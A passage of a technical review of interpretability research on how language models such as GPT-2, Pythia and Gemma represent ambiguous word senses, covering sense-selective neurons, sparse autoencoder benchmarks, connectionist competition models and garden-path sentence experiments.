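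The ratio generally fell with depth:

| Model | First layer | Last layer | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

In GPT-2, the contribution of word form fell from about 87% to 65% of the total across the layers. This fits the other evidence that the layers gradually add information about a word's sense. ELECTRA is an exception, since word form's share rises again in the later layers. This may be because ELECTRA was trained to detect words that had been swapped for others, which requires information about the exact word in the final layers.

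The ratio probably overstates how much the causal models confuse the two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the ambiguous word, but in ordinary sentences the clue to its meaning may come after the word, where it can't affect a causal model's activations at that word. Synonyms are also rarely exact, which makes the effect of sharing a meaning look smaller than it is.

The ratio also depends on the choice of words and text. With 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Word form still mattered more than meaning at every layer, but these ratios are well above those from the main collection.

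### Neurons for a single sense

Ait Hou and Hwa next examined neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they compared its average activation in sentences with sense A and sense B:

selectivity = |average for A − average for B| / standard deviation within a sense

A neuron whose activation averages 1.5 for the lender sense of "bank" and 0.5 for the riverside sense, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has a selectivity of 2.5. Neurons counted as sense-selective if they scored above 2, and as sense-blind if they scored below 0.5 and were more active than the median neuron.

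In each layer of GPT-2, between 0.7% and 0.9% of the neurons were sense-selective, or about 22 to 27 out of 3,072. The share was also below 1% throughout BERT and ELECTRA, but reached 1.8% in the first layer of Pythia-1B. With a looser threshold of 1.5, the share stayed below 2%.

Even these small numbers may include neurons that scored high by chance. If activations followed a bell curve, a neuron with no preference for either sense would score above 2 about 1.3% of the time with five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03% with ten. The average was about ten sentences per sense, so most of the sense-selective neurons could be genuine, but many of those found for words with few sentences may not be.

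To see what each group of neurons represents, Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes to identify the sense from a group's activations in GPT-2:

| Neurons | Sense identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% |
| Random | 68.9% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% |

All three groups identified the word about equally well (around 85%). Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sense-blind neurons represent the word's form but not its sense.

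However, they had sorted the neurons by how much their activations differed between the senses. If they tested the probes on the same sentences they used for sorting, the sorting itself produced much of the gap between 91.1% and 41.9%. The figure for random neurons is more informative because those neurons weren't selected for sense, yet probes trained on them still identified it well above chance.

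In a separate test on 20 nouns, Ait Hou and Hwa trained a classifier for each noun to identify its sense from different groups of GPT-2's neurons. Accuracy was 89.8% with the most selective quarter of the neurons, 88.3% with all of them, and 83.6% with the sense-blind ones. Neurons that seem blind to sense therefore contain a good deal of information about it together.

This is possible because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose that 100 neurons each have a selectivity of 0.4, so that all of them count as sense-blind, and that their random variations are independent. Adding up their activations, with the sign reversed for those that prefer sense B, multiplies the difference between the senses by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10. The sum has a selectivity of 4, twice the threshold for a sense-selective neuron. Real neurons aren't independent, so the gain would be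 smaller. Still, a layer with few sense-selective neurons may represent senses well, as directions across many neurons.

### Removing the neurons

To find out whether the model uses these neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa ablated them, replacing their activations with averages. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. For 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons ablated in each case, perplexity changed as follows:

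| Neurons ablated | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Sentences with sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Removing the neurons for one sense damaged predictions for that sense and hardly affected predictions for the other. Specificity is the difference between these two effects. On average, the two groups of sense-selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific as the sense-blind group.

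Most of that average comes from sense B. The effect for sense A is less convincing, because removing random neurons changed the same sentences' perplexity slightly more, and in the opposite direction. Another test gives clearer support. In sentences set aside for testing, GPT-2 preferred words that fit the intended sense 73% of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1.

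In the smallest models, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating other neurons, but at 12 to 13 billion parameters the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. Redundancy may explain the drop, as with the attention heads in Pythia-410M.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to change a model's predictions for one sense of a word without affecting the other, using ROME, a method that edits what a model has learned by changing its MLP weights. Limiting the edits to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. This improvement was statistically reliable but too small to suggest that these neurons store a sense by themselves.

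### Autoencoder features that respond to both senses

If the senses are spread over many neurons, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. Ait Hou and Hwa tested existing autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Depending on the layer and the autoencoder, 18% to 36% of the features that were active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses. For GPT-2, an autoencoder with about 128,000 features did no better overall than one with 32,000.

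This may not be a problem. A feature for nouns should respond equally to both senses of "bank", and so should a feature for the word "bank" itself. The autoencoders for GPT-2 reconstruct the residual stream, which still contains much of the word's starting vector, so they should have some features of this kind. These features would be a defect only if the autoencoder had no others that distinguished the senses. One test is whether the strongest feature changes with the sense.

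Ait Hou and Hwa highlight a feature in GPT-2 that responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Although its automatically generated label describes it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs, they argue that it represents word form. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word. It may represent something more general, mostly unrelated to spelling or sense.

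### Is it feature superposition?

Standard measures count a neuron as polysemantic if it responds to both the lender and the riverside senses of "bank", and researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by feature superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this is a mistake if the neuron is responding to the word itself, because it then represents one word form rather than two unrelated concepts.

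The argument is sound, but it applies to only some polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score to account for neurons that detect word forms. After the correction, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons previously counted as polysemantic no longer were, which they call a conservative estimate. They also report that about 57% of the input pairs that activated such neurons shared a word form, but those inputs were chosen for their ambiguous words.

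Their evidence that these neurons detect word forms also has a weakness. They found form detectors without using sense labels, by looking for neurons that responded consistently to one word and differently to others. About 67% of these were sense-blind, and only 0.1% were sense-selective. But a neuron chosen because its activation hardly varies between sentences with "bank" is unlikely to differ much between the word's two senses.

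They also tried to remove the word-form signal. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activations of a synonym from those of the word and found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions from GPT-2's activations reduced the gap between same-word and same-meaning similarity from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. Some of this change is inevitable, because removing the directions in which words differ from their synonyms makes synonyms look more alike. The paper also reports that same-word similarity rose and synonym similarity fell, which is inconsistent with these results because it would have widened the gap.

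Models may use feature superposition even to represent word forms. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, so it can't give every token its own neuron. A neuron that detects "bank" may well detect unrelated words too. Ait Hou and Hwa deny only that a shared response to two senses of one word is evidence for superposition.

They also acknowledge that neurons that respond to every sense of a word probably carry a useful representation from before the model settles on a sense. That representation could be only the word's identity, or it could contain both meanings. For example, a neuron could respond to "bank" in every context and add a little of both the money direction and the river direction to the residual stream. It would count as a word-form neuron based on its activations, but its output would be a mixture of both senses that later layers could resolve.

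Two further measurements would help distinguish these possibilities. If a neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" also responds to "lender" and "shore", it represents two concepts, as feature superposition would predict. If it responds only to "bank", researchers could measure what it adds to the residual stream and whether that makes words such as "loan" and "river" more likely.

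## Does the strongest activation decide the sense?

If a layer adds a little of both meanings to the vector for "bank", later layers have to favour one of them. Under the simplest rule, winner-take-all selection, the meaning with the larger activation would stay active and the other would drop to zero. In the 1980s, researchers built networks that worked roughly like this to model how people understand ambiguous words. A transformer has no such rule for word senses, but people who study transformers often apply one when they look up the most active feature and assume that it reveals a word's sense.

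### Two meanings at first, then one

People rarely notice the unwanted meaning of a word, but experiments suggest that it is briefly active. *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension* (Onifer and Swinney, 1981) describes how Swinney tested this in 1979. While listening to sentences whose context strongly favoured one meaning of an ambiguous word, volunteers had to decide whether strings of letters on a screen were words. People make this decision faster when they have just come across something related, an effect called priming. If "bank" in a sentence about fishing sped up responses to "money", for instance, the financial meaning must have been active.

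Immediately after the ambiguous word, the volunteers responded faster to words related to either meaning than to unrelated words. Four syllables later, they responded faster only to words related to the meaning that fit the context.

Hogaboam and Perfetti had proposed a different account, in which people retrieve one meaning at a time, starting with the most common, and stop at the first that fits. Most experiments had used words whose two meanings were about equally common. If half of the listeners started with one meaning and half with the other, the averages would show priming for both.

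Onifer and Swinney therefore chose 16 words with one dominant meaning, which an average of 89% of people thought of first. If listeners stop at the first meaning that fits, they should never reach the rare meaning in a sentence that favours the dominant one. Yet words related to the rare meaning were also primed when they appeared immediately after the ambiguous word. When they appeared 1.5 seconds later, only words related to the fitting meaning were primed.

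The stronger claim that context has no influence on which meanings first become active has less support. *Hitting the Right Pitch* points out that the studies counted finding no difference between meanings that fit the context and meanings that don't as support for this claim, but an experiment can easily miss a real difference. *The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity* (2024) describes later theories that give context a larger role. In one, both meanings become active and compete, but context affects how they start out. In another, a strong enough context keeps even the dominant meaning from becoming active.

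### Networks in which senses compete

*Toward Connectionist Parsing* (Small, Cottrell and Shastri, 1982) describes a network designed around Swinney's finding. The network has units for words, their senses, and the roles in an event, such as the thing thrown. Units that support each other have excitatory links, and incompatible units have inhibitory links.

Small and colleagues sketched how their network should process the sentence "A man threw up a ball", since they were still building a version with 20 to 30 ambiguous words. "Threw" activates a unit for propelling something. "Up" then activates a unit for vomiting, which needs both words, and this unit becomes the most active because "threw up" usually means vomiting. "A ball" excites the role of a propelled object and inhibits the role of a vomited one, so the propelling sense becomes the most active again. "Dinner" would have the opposite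 effect.

Cottrell and Small published a fuller model in 1983. According to Selman (1989), the first such networks for understanding language all dealt with word senses, partly because activation spreading along links is a natural way to model priming.

Two units are enough to show how the competition works. Let x₁ be the activation of the riverside sense of "bank" and x₂ that of the lender sense. Each receives an input I from the word and its context, and each inhibits the other with strength w. In a simplified version of such networks, both units update together in small steps:

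x₁ ← x₁ + 0.1 · (max(0, I₁ − w·x₂) − x₁)

x₂ ← x₂ + 0.1 · (max(0, I₂ − w·x₁) − x₂)

At each step, a unit moves a tenth of the way toward its input minus the inhibition from its rival. Suppose the inputs are 0.6 for riverside and 0.5 for lender. With w = 0.5, the units settle at about 0.47 and 0.27, so both senses stay active. With w = 1.5 and both units starting from zero, the result is different:

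| Steps | Riverside | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Final state | 0.60 | 0 |

Both senses become active at first, then the lender sense fades, much as in Swinney's experiment. But inhibition alone doesn't guarantee that only one sense stays active. With these inputs, the lender sense disappears only if w is at least about 0.83.

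The sense with the stronger input doesn't always win, either. With w = 1.5, if the lender sense starts at 0.3 and the riverside sense at zero, the lender sense wins and settles at 0.5. An earlier sentence about money could give it that head start. Once a sense has won, it is also hard to displace. When the riverside sense reaches 0.6, it subtracts 0.9 from the lender sense's input, so later context would have to raise that input from 0.5 to above 0.9 for the lender sense to recover.

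Pollack and Waltz (1982), in *Natural Language Processing Using Spreading Activation And Lateral Inhibition*, applied the same idea to whole sentences. "John ate up the street" can mean that John ate somewhere up the street or, absurdly, that he ate the street itself. In their hand-built network, each node receives its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of its link. A total contribution of 1 raises the node to its maximum, and a total of −1 removes all its activation.

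Without any knowledge of what people eat, the network at first favoured both the sentence in which "up" belongs to "the street" and the verb phrase "ate up", even though the two contradict each other. After about 30 cycles it settled on "up the street". Pollack and Waltz then added four nodes representing the fact that a street is more likely to be a place to eat than a thing to eat. With these added, the nodes for "ate up" were all losing activation rapidly after 15 cycles.

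They suggested that irreversible inhibition might explain why readers get stuck on sentences such as "The prime number few". By the time "few" shows that "number" is a verb, the network would already have suppressed the verb reading. In a later description of their work, *Phenomenologically Plausible Parsing* (1984), the network likewise starts out unstable and settles on one interpretation.

### Competition without a unit for each sense

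Kawamoto and Anderson's *Lexical Access Using a Neural Network* (1984) represents each dictionary entry as a pattern of 64 numbers, with 16 each for spelling, pronunciation, part of speech and meaning. No single unit stands for a particular sense. The noun "wind" (weather) and the verb "wind" (rotate) have the same spelling pattern but differ in the other three parts.

Kawamoto and Anderson gave the network a spelling and let it fill in the other numbers by repeating the update

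x(t+1) = BOUND[(A + aI) · x(t)]

Here A holds the learned connections between the numbers, a is a decay constant, I is the identity matrix, and BOUND keeps every number within fixed limits. The updates continued until all the numbers had reached their limits. The researchers tracked the process by measuring how closely the meaning part matched each stored meaning.

Both meanings of "wind" were partly active at first, even when a cue pointed to one of them. With no cue, the network settled on the noun, which had been more frequent in training. A strong enough cue made it settle on the verb, but a weak one did not. Frequency and context thus both affected the outcome by changing how strongly the patterns became active.

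Cottrell came to regard separate sense units as a major weakness of his own model. In *Toward Connectionist Semantics* (Cottrell, 1987), he notes that "truck" suggests a small plastic toy in "Billy picked up the truck" and a real truck in "Superman picked up the truck". In "Tommy lugged the truck up the hill", it suggests something in between, and no list of senses could cover every size. He proposed representing a meaning as a pattern of many small features that context can adjust.

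Such a network can blend options instead of choosing one. Cottrell describes Rumelhart and colleagues' model of rooms, which has units for furniture and other properties. Given "bed" and "sofa", which rarely occur together, it settled on a large bedroom with a fireplace. Blending like this is useful for a polyseme, a word with related senses, but not for "bank", which can't mean a mix of a lender and a riverside.

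Networks with distributed patterns also suggest another explanation for Swinney's result. In 1989 Masson showed that such a network can produce priming for both meanings while activating only one at a time. It processes the ambiguous word and the test word together, so the test word helps determine which meaning becomes active. After "bank", the test word "money" could draw the network toward the lender meaning, and on another trial "river" could draw it toward the riverside meaning. Both test words would then show priming when the results are averaged over trials. The priming experiments therefore show that either meaning is available immediately after the word, but not necessarily that both are active together.

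### Where competition enters a transformer

A transformer's architecture has no inhibitory links between the senses of a word. In the toy example, "muddy" raised the river value of "bank" from 0.4 to 1.3 and left the finance value at 0.8. In the two-unit network, the same increase would have pushed the finance value down. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, instead of one update that repeats until the state stops changing. It can reach the last layer with both values still high.

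Softmax does make options compete, because its outputs have to add up to one:

| Scores | Softmax | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 2 and 0 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.993 and 0.007 | 10 and 0 |

The first score is twice the second in both rows, but softmax depends on the difference between them, which grows from 1 to 5. Scores of 102 and 101 would again give 0.73 and 0.27. As the difference increases, the softmax output for the higher score approaches 1.

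However, softmax in an attention head divides weight among tokens, not senses. If the query for "bank" in "the muddy bank" were five times as large, "muddy" would get a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.6, and the head would add 1.49 to the river value instead of 0.9. The finance value would still be 0.8, even though the head would attend almost entirely to "muddy".

At the output, softmax divides the probability among possible next tokens, so "loan" and "mud" compete. One token can get most of the probability even if both senses are active inside the model. But a token such as "and" fits either sense, so its probability is weak evidence of which sense is stronger.

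Rescaling causes a weaker form of competition. Before each attention and MLP step, Llama models divide a token's vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared value, and then multiply each entry by a learned factor. If we ignore the learned factors, the starting vector for "bank", (1.0, 0.8, 0.4), becomes about (1.29, 1.03, 0.52). After "muddy", (1.0, 0.8, 1.3) becomes about (0.95, 0.76, 1.23). Raising the river value reduces the rescaled finance value from 1.03 to 0.76. But rescaling preserves the ratio between the two values, so it can't eliminate either.

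A model could learn inhibition in its MLP weights, as in the imagined neuron that computes ReLU(river − finance) and subtracts 1.6 times the result from the finance value. Suppose "muddy" occurs in a longer sentence and gets an attention weight of only 0.3. It then adds 0.45 to the river value, and "bank" becomes (1.0, 0.8, 0.85). River leads finance by 0.05, so the neuron lowers the finance value by just 0.08, to 0.72. If the next two layers contained the same neuron, the finance value would fall to 0.51 and then to slightly below zero. Several layers with learned inhibition could therefore turn a small lead into nearly winner-take-all selection.

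It is unclear whether trained models do this for word senses. If the two senses of a word strongly suppressed each other, removing the neurons for the unwanted sense should help the model predict text that uses the other one. Ait Hou and Hwa removed such neurons in GPT-2, and it made hardly any difference. This is weak evidence against strong suppression, because the context may already have made the unwanted sense inactive, leaving little to remove.

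### Context or magnitude?

In all the networks described here, context influences the sense by changing activations. "A ball" changes the activations in Small and colleagues' network, and "muddy" changes the river value in the toy transformer. The networks differ in how those activations then affect the outcome. In a network with strong inhibition, the sense that becomes more active suppresses the other. In a transformer, each later component applies its own learned weights to the vector, so the largest value may not affect that component's output.

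In the earlier vector (1.0, 0.8, 0.85), the word-form value is 1.0, the finance value is 0.8 and the river value is 0.85. If the model scores "mud" as 3 × river and "loan" as 3 × finance, "mud" gets 54% of the probability and "loan" 46%. If it scores "loan" as 4 × finance instead, "loan" gets 66%, even though the river value is still larger than the finance value. The word-form value is the largest of the three, but neither score uses it.

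To test for winner-take-all selection without changing the text, researchers could take a sentence about fishing, gradually add the lender direction to the vector for "bank" in a middle layer, and measure the scores for words such as "loan" and "mud" a few tokens later. If selection is winner-take-all, the scores should hardly change until the lender sense overtakes the riverside sense, and then change abruptly. If the later layers add up the evidence instead, the scores should change smoothly. Probabilities would be less suitable, because softmax can turn a smooth change in the scores into an abrupt change in the probabilities.

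### The strongest feature as a test of sense

A researcher who looks only at a model's most active feature is applying a winner-take-all rule from outside the model. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a benchmark built on this rule. Each of its 1,112 pairs of contexts shares an ambiguous word, which has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half. One example pairs "space" in a sentence about astronauts with the "space" between someone's teeth.

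For each pair, they compared the sparse autoencoder features most active at the word in the two contexts. The features should match if the word has the same sense in both contexts and differ if it doesn't. Most of the experiments used layer 4 of GPT-2 small and autoencoders with 24,576 features.

The toy example shows how this rule can fail:

| Context | Vector for "bank" | Largest entry | River − finance |
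|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) | word form | −0.4 |
| Weak river clue | (1.0, 0.8, 0.85) | word form | 0.05 |
| Strong river clue | (1.0, 0.8, 1.3) | river | 0.5 |

The balance shifts from finance to river between the first two rows, but the largest entry stays the same. The largest entry changes between the last two rows, although both favour the river. Ait Hou and Hwa found that many features respond to both senses of a word, which suggests that the first kind of error, missing a change of sense, could be common in real models.

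### Autoencoders that keep only the winners

Minegishi and colleagues also compared rules for deciding which features an autoencoder keeps after it computes a value for each one. ReLU keeps all positive values, and JumpReLU keeps only those above a threshold. TopK, a winner-take-all rule with k winners, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers using TopK set the number of active features directly, so they don't need a training penalty to limit it, which would also shrink the activations.

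TopK can make a model look more decided than it is. If an autoencoder had one feature for each entry of (1.0, 0.8, 0.85), then with k = 2 it would keep word form and river and drop finance. A researcher might conclude that the model had lost the financial meaning, when only the autoencoder had removed it. Minegishi and colleagues used much larger values of k, mostly from 96 to 384, so their autoencoders would have dropped only weaker features.

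They scored the results mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same sense. Recall is the share of same-sense pairs that have the same top feature. The table gives the best F1 for each method at layer 4. The precision for ReLU is calculated from its other two figures. The last row shows the score for always answering "same".

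| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.762 |
| JumpReLU | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| TopK (k = 384) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.655 |
| Always "same" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 |

Minegishi and colleagues rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. They conclude that JumpReLU and TopK, which researchers developed to reconstruct activations accurately with few features, don't necessarily represent meaning better. ReLU was also clearly ahead at layer 6, with an F1 of 0.751.

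JumpReLU's higher F1 score than TopK's means little. JumpReLU only matched the score of a method that always answers "same", because its top feature almost never changed between contexts. TopK's precision and recall imply that it classified about 67% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for JumpReLU. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it gives no credit for correctly recognising that two senses differ. For ReLU, the figures in the table imply 72% accuracy, although the paper elsewhere reports 66% for what seems to be the same setting. At layer 6, the best TopK version scored slightly higher than the best JumpReLU version even on F1.

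Larger autoencoders improved accuracy up to a point. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, but doubling the number of features again brought no further gain.

Minegishi and colleagues also tested autoencoders that other researchers had released:

| Model | Pairs classified correctly | Different senses, different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 38% |
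| Pythia-70M | 51% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 30% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature was hardly better than guessing. Even for GPT-2, it stayed the same in 62% of the pairs where the word had different senses. These models may still separate the senses in other features.

### Results by layer and component

The last column of that table shows what Minegishi and colleagues call specificity, the share of different-sense pairs in which the top feature differs. In GPT-2 small, specificity increased from about layer 6 of 12 onward. At layer 4, it was much higher for the attention output than for the MLP output or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish a word's senses.

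But any change in the top feature raises specificity, whatever the reason. If an autoencoder's top feature were chosen at random from 24,576, it would almost never be the same twice, and specificity would be close to 100%. Minegishi and colleagues note this and recommend also looking at accuracy or F1.

The attention output had a lower F1 score than the MLP output and the residual stream. Its top feature apparently also changed often when the sense stayed the same. We would expect this because attention brings in information from the surrounding words, which differ between any two sentences. A similar explanation could apply to the deeper layers, where GPT-2's vectors are more specific to their context. The results are compatible with attention and the deeper layers disambiguating words, but they don't show whether the top feature changed because of the sense or because of the context.

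### What the top feature represents

Minegishi and colleagues checked whether top features represent meanings by passing some of them through GPT-2's output matrix, as in the logit lens. For "space" in the sentence about astronauts, the highest-scoring words included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" meaning the gap between someone's teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". These words fit the two senses well, although "shuttle" also appeared in the second list.

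The "ball" example was less convincing. For a ball that rolls into a pocket, the feature favoured "handler" and "player". For a ball that was emptying out before a fire alarm, the leading tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". Minegishi and colleagues connect another token on the list, "park", with a social gathering, but it more plausibly completes "ballpark". This feature seems to represent ways of continuing the letters "ball" rather than the sense of a dance. PS-Eval would still count the pair as a success because the two top features differ.

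Minegishi and colleagues warn that the most active feature may have nothing to do with a word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active features instead. They had already done this for pairs of contexts in which a word has different senses, and found larger cosine distances between the autoencoder's features than between GPT-2's original activations. But they don't report this comparison for pairs in which the word has the same sense. An autoencoder might increase the distance between any two contexts, so this result doesn't show that it separates senses better.

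### Comparing the two senses directly

A more direct method is to look for the direction in which the two senses differ. Researchers would average the vectors for "bank" in sentences about rivers, do the same for sentences about lenders, and subtract one average from the other. In the toy example, the riverside sense is (1, 0, 1.2) and the lender sense is (1, 1.2, 0), so the difference is

(0, −1.2, 1.2)

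The word-form entry cancels because it is the same for both senses. Multiplying this direction entry by entry with a vector for "bank" and adding the products gives a score of 1.2 × (river − finance). A positive score indicates the riverside sense. For the vector (1.0, 0.8, 0.85), the score is 0.06, which correctly indicates a slight preference for the riverside sense that the largest entry does not show.

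Real senses may differ slightly in many activations, and a classifier can learn how much weight to give each difference. That is how Ait Hou and Hwa could identify senses from neurons that individually seemed not to distinguish them. To find out whether the model uses the direction defined by those weights, researchers would also have to change the vector along it and check whether the model's predictions change to match.

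The difference between the two senses' activations can't show on its own whether both are active. In both (1.0, 1.2, 1.25) and (1.0, 0.05, 0.1), the last number, for the river sense, is 0.05 higher than the middle number, for the other sense. But the first vector represents both senses strongly, and the second vector hardly represents either. To detect whether both senses are active at once, a researcher needs to measure each one separately.

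## Does a model keep both senses when the clue is missing or comes later?

"They met at the bank" contains no reliable clue to the sense of "bank", and "The bank was steep" has one only after the ambiguous word. A model that reads from left to right has to process "bank" without a clue in both cases. It could settle on the likelier sense at once, keep both active, or choose neither until a later word decides it. The model's predictions are easy to inspect but aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Experiments on internal activations provide better evidence, although the most detailed one is about sentence structure rather than word senses.

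### What a mixed prediction can show

Suppose a text begins "She went to the bank and", and that the bank is a lender with probability 0.7 and a riverside with probability 0.3. The most accurate prediction for the next word w is a weighted sum:

p(w) = 0.7 · p(w | finance) + 0.3 · p(w | river)

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the general version of this formula, which adds up a word's probability under every possible reading of a sentence, weighted by the probability of each reading. With some invented numbers, it works out like this:

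| Next word | If finance | If river | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| deposited | 0.10 | 0 | 0.070 |
| fished | 0 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| sat | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.095 |

"Sat" is the most likely of the three, although it fits the less likely sense better. If the next word is "sat", the probability of the river sense rises from 0.3 to 0.06 / 0.095, or about 0.63, so one vague word is enough to make it the more likely sense.

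A model can make these predictions without representing two senses. A table of how often each word follows "bank and" in a large corpus would contain the numbers in the last column, but nothing about lenders or rivers. The predictions also don't determine the weight on each sense, since 0.024 could be 0.3 × 0.08 or 0.6 × 0.04. And because softmax gives every token some probability, a small probability for "fished" is by itself only weak evidence that the model represents the river sense.

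Changing one sense without the other would give stronger evidence. If a model had a separate component for the river sense and a researcher removed it, "deposited" should rise to 0.10, "sat" should fall to 0.05, and "fished" should disappear. The table of counts has no such component.

The same problem affects experiments that let a model continue a text. *When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) describes one in which Aina and Linzen had language models continue ambiguous sentence beginnings and found that the models followed more than one reading. But the continuations are samples from the models' predictions, so they can't show how the models arrived at those predictions.

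Another argument compares human reading times with a model's predictions. "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" is grammatical if someone fed lamb to the girl, but most readers first assume that the girl was feeding the lamb, and they slow down when "remained" rules this out. Timkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which such sentences slowed people by more than 300 milliseconds. GPT-2 also gives the ending a low probability, but only low enough to predict a delay of about 8 milliseconds. Perhaps the predicted delay is so small because language models keep the unusual reading active.

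Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word from an explicit analysis of the sentence so far. They limited how many analyses a model could keep, from 1,000 down to 1. The predicted delay grew when the models kept only a few analyses, but shrank again when they kept just one, because the parsing was so poor. No setting predicted a delay close to the human one. Even when the researchers removed every analysis with the correct reading, the models still gave too much probability to words that the remaining reading made ungrammatical. These models aren't transformers, but the result shows that a word can be fairly unsurprising to a model that hasn't kept the reading the word requires.

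### Two readings of "signed the bill"

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the two readings inside Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, both causal models. They used garden-path sentences, which begin as if they had one structure but turn out to have another, and stopped each one before the deciding word:

| Beginning | Object reading | Subject reading |
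|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | next token "," | next token "was" |
| The guitarist knew the song | next token "." | next token "was" |

In the object reading, the politician signed the bill. In the subject reading, the politician signed something unnamed, and "the bill" begins a new clause. Hanna and Mueller used 24 sentences of each type. They also tested a third type but dropped it from the later experiments because Pythia gave little probability to either continuation.

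Both models favoured the object reading after "signed the bill" and the subject reading after "knew the song". The comma became more likely when the researchers replaced the verb with "rejected", which needs an object, and less likely when they used "arrived", which can't have one.

To find the causes of these preferences, Hanna and Mueller used existing sparse autoencoders, with 32,768 features each for Pythia. They estimated each feature's effect on the difference m between the probabilities of the two continuations:

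effect ≈ a · (average slope of m as the feature goes from 0 to a)

Here a is the feature's activation. They kept the features with the largest effects, 65 for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences in Pythia, and labelled them by hand. Most of those in the early layers detected a single word, such as "the". Several in later layers detected grammatical roles, including objects, subjects and the ends of clauses.

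The researchers tested these labels by steering the model. In the "signed" sentences, they set the subject features to 2.0 at "bill" and the object features to zero. They also switched the end-of-clause features on at "signed" and off at "bill". These changes shifted Pythia's preference from the comma to "was". The opposite changes reversed its preference in the "knew" sentences, and altering the same number of random features had no effect. The steering also worked on nearly 8,000 more sentences of each type.

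In Gemma, steering reversed the preference in the "signed" sentences too. In the "knew" sentences, it made the full stop more likely than "was", but it mostly made the model predict something else. The probability of the full stop rose only from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion.

### Were both readings active at once?

On ambiguous sentences, more than half of Pythia's features for each reading were active, and their average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both readings.

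If the reported shares are averages over the same sentences, at least some sentences must have activated features for both readings. If the model had instead chosen the object reading in some sentences and the subject reading in others, the shares of active features for the two readings would add up to at most 100%, and they couldn't both exceed half.

The way the researchers chose the features weakens the result somewhat. A feature with zero activation has an estimated effect of zero, so every feature they selected had to be active in at least some of these sentences. A comparison with clear sentences would also help. If the subject features were equally active in "After the politician rejected the bill", their activity wouldn't show that the model was representing the subject reading.

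Hanna and Mueller did run this comparison for a second kind of evidence, probes they trained to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun. In every layer of Pythia but the last, the probes gave moderate probability to both readings of the ambiguous sentences, but they usually gave some probability to both readings of the clear sentences too. A probe's probabilities come from a softmax, so they are never exactly zero. Still, in layers 3 and 4, about 35% to 45% of the features that Hanna and Mueller had selected were also among the most important for the probes.

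The selected features explain only part of the models' behaviour. The researchers measured this as faithfulness, with m now standing for the difference between the two continuations' logits:

F = (m with only the selected features − m with no features) / (m of the full model − m with no features)

A value of 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full model's preference. In Pythia, they recovered a fifth of the preference for the "knew" sentences (F = 0.20) and exaggerated it more than threefold for the "signed" sentences (F = 3.48), probably because the selection missed many features that favour the object reading. For Gemma, F was 0.07 for "knew" and 0.23 for "signed". These scores are poor, especially since the calculation included all features from the earliest layers, selected or not. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand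 in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

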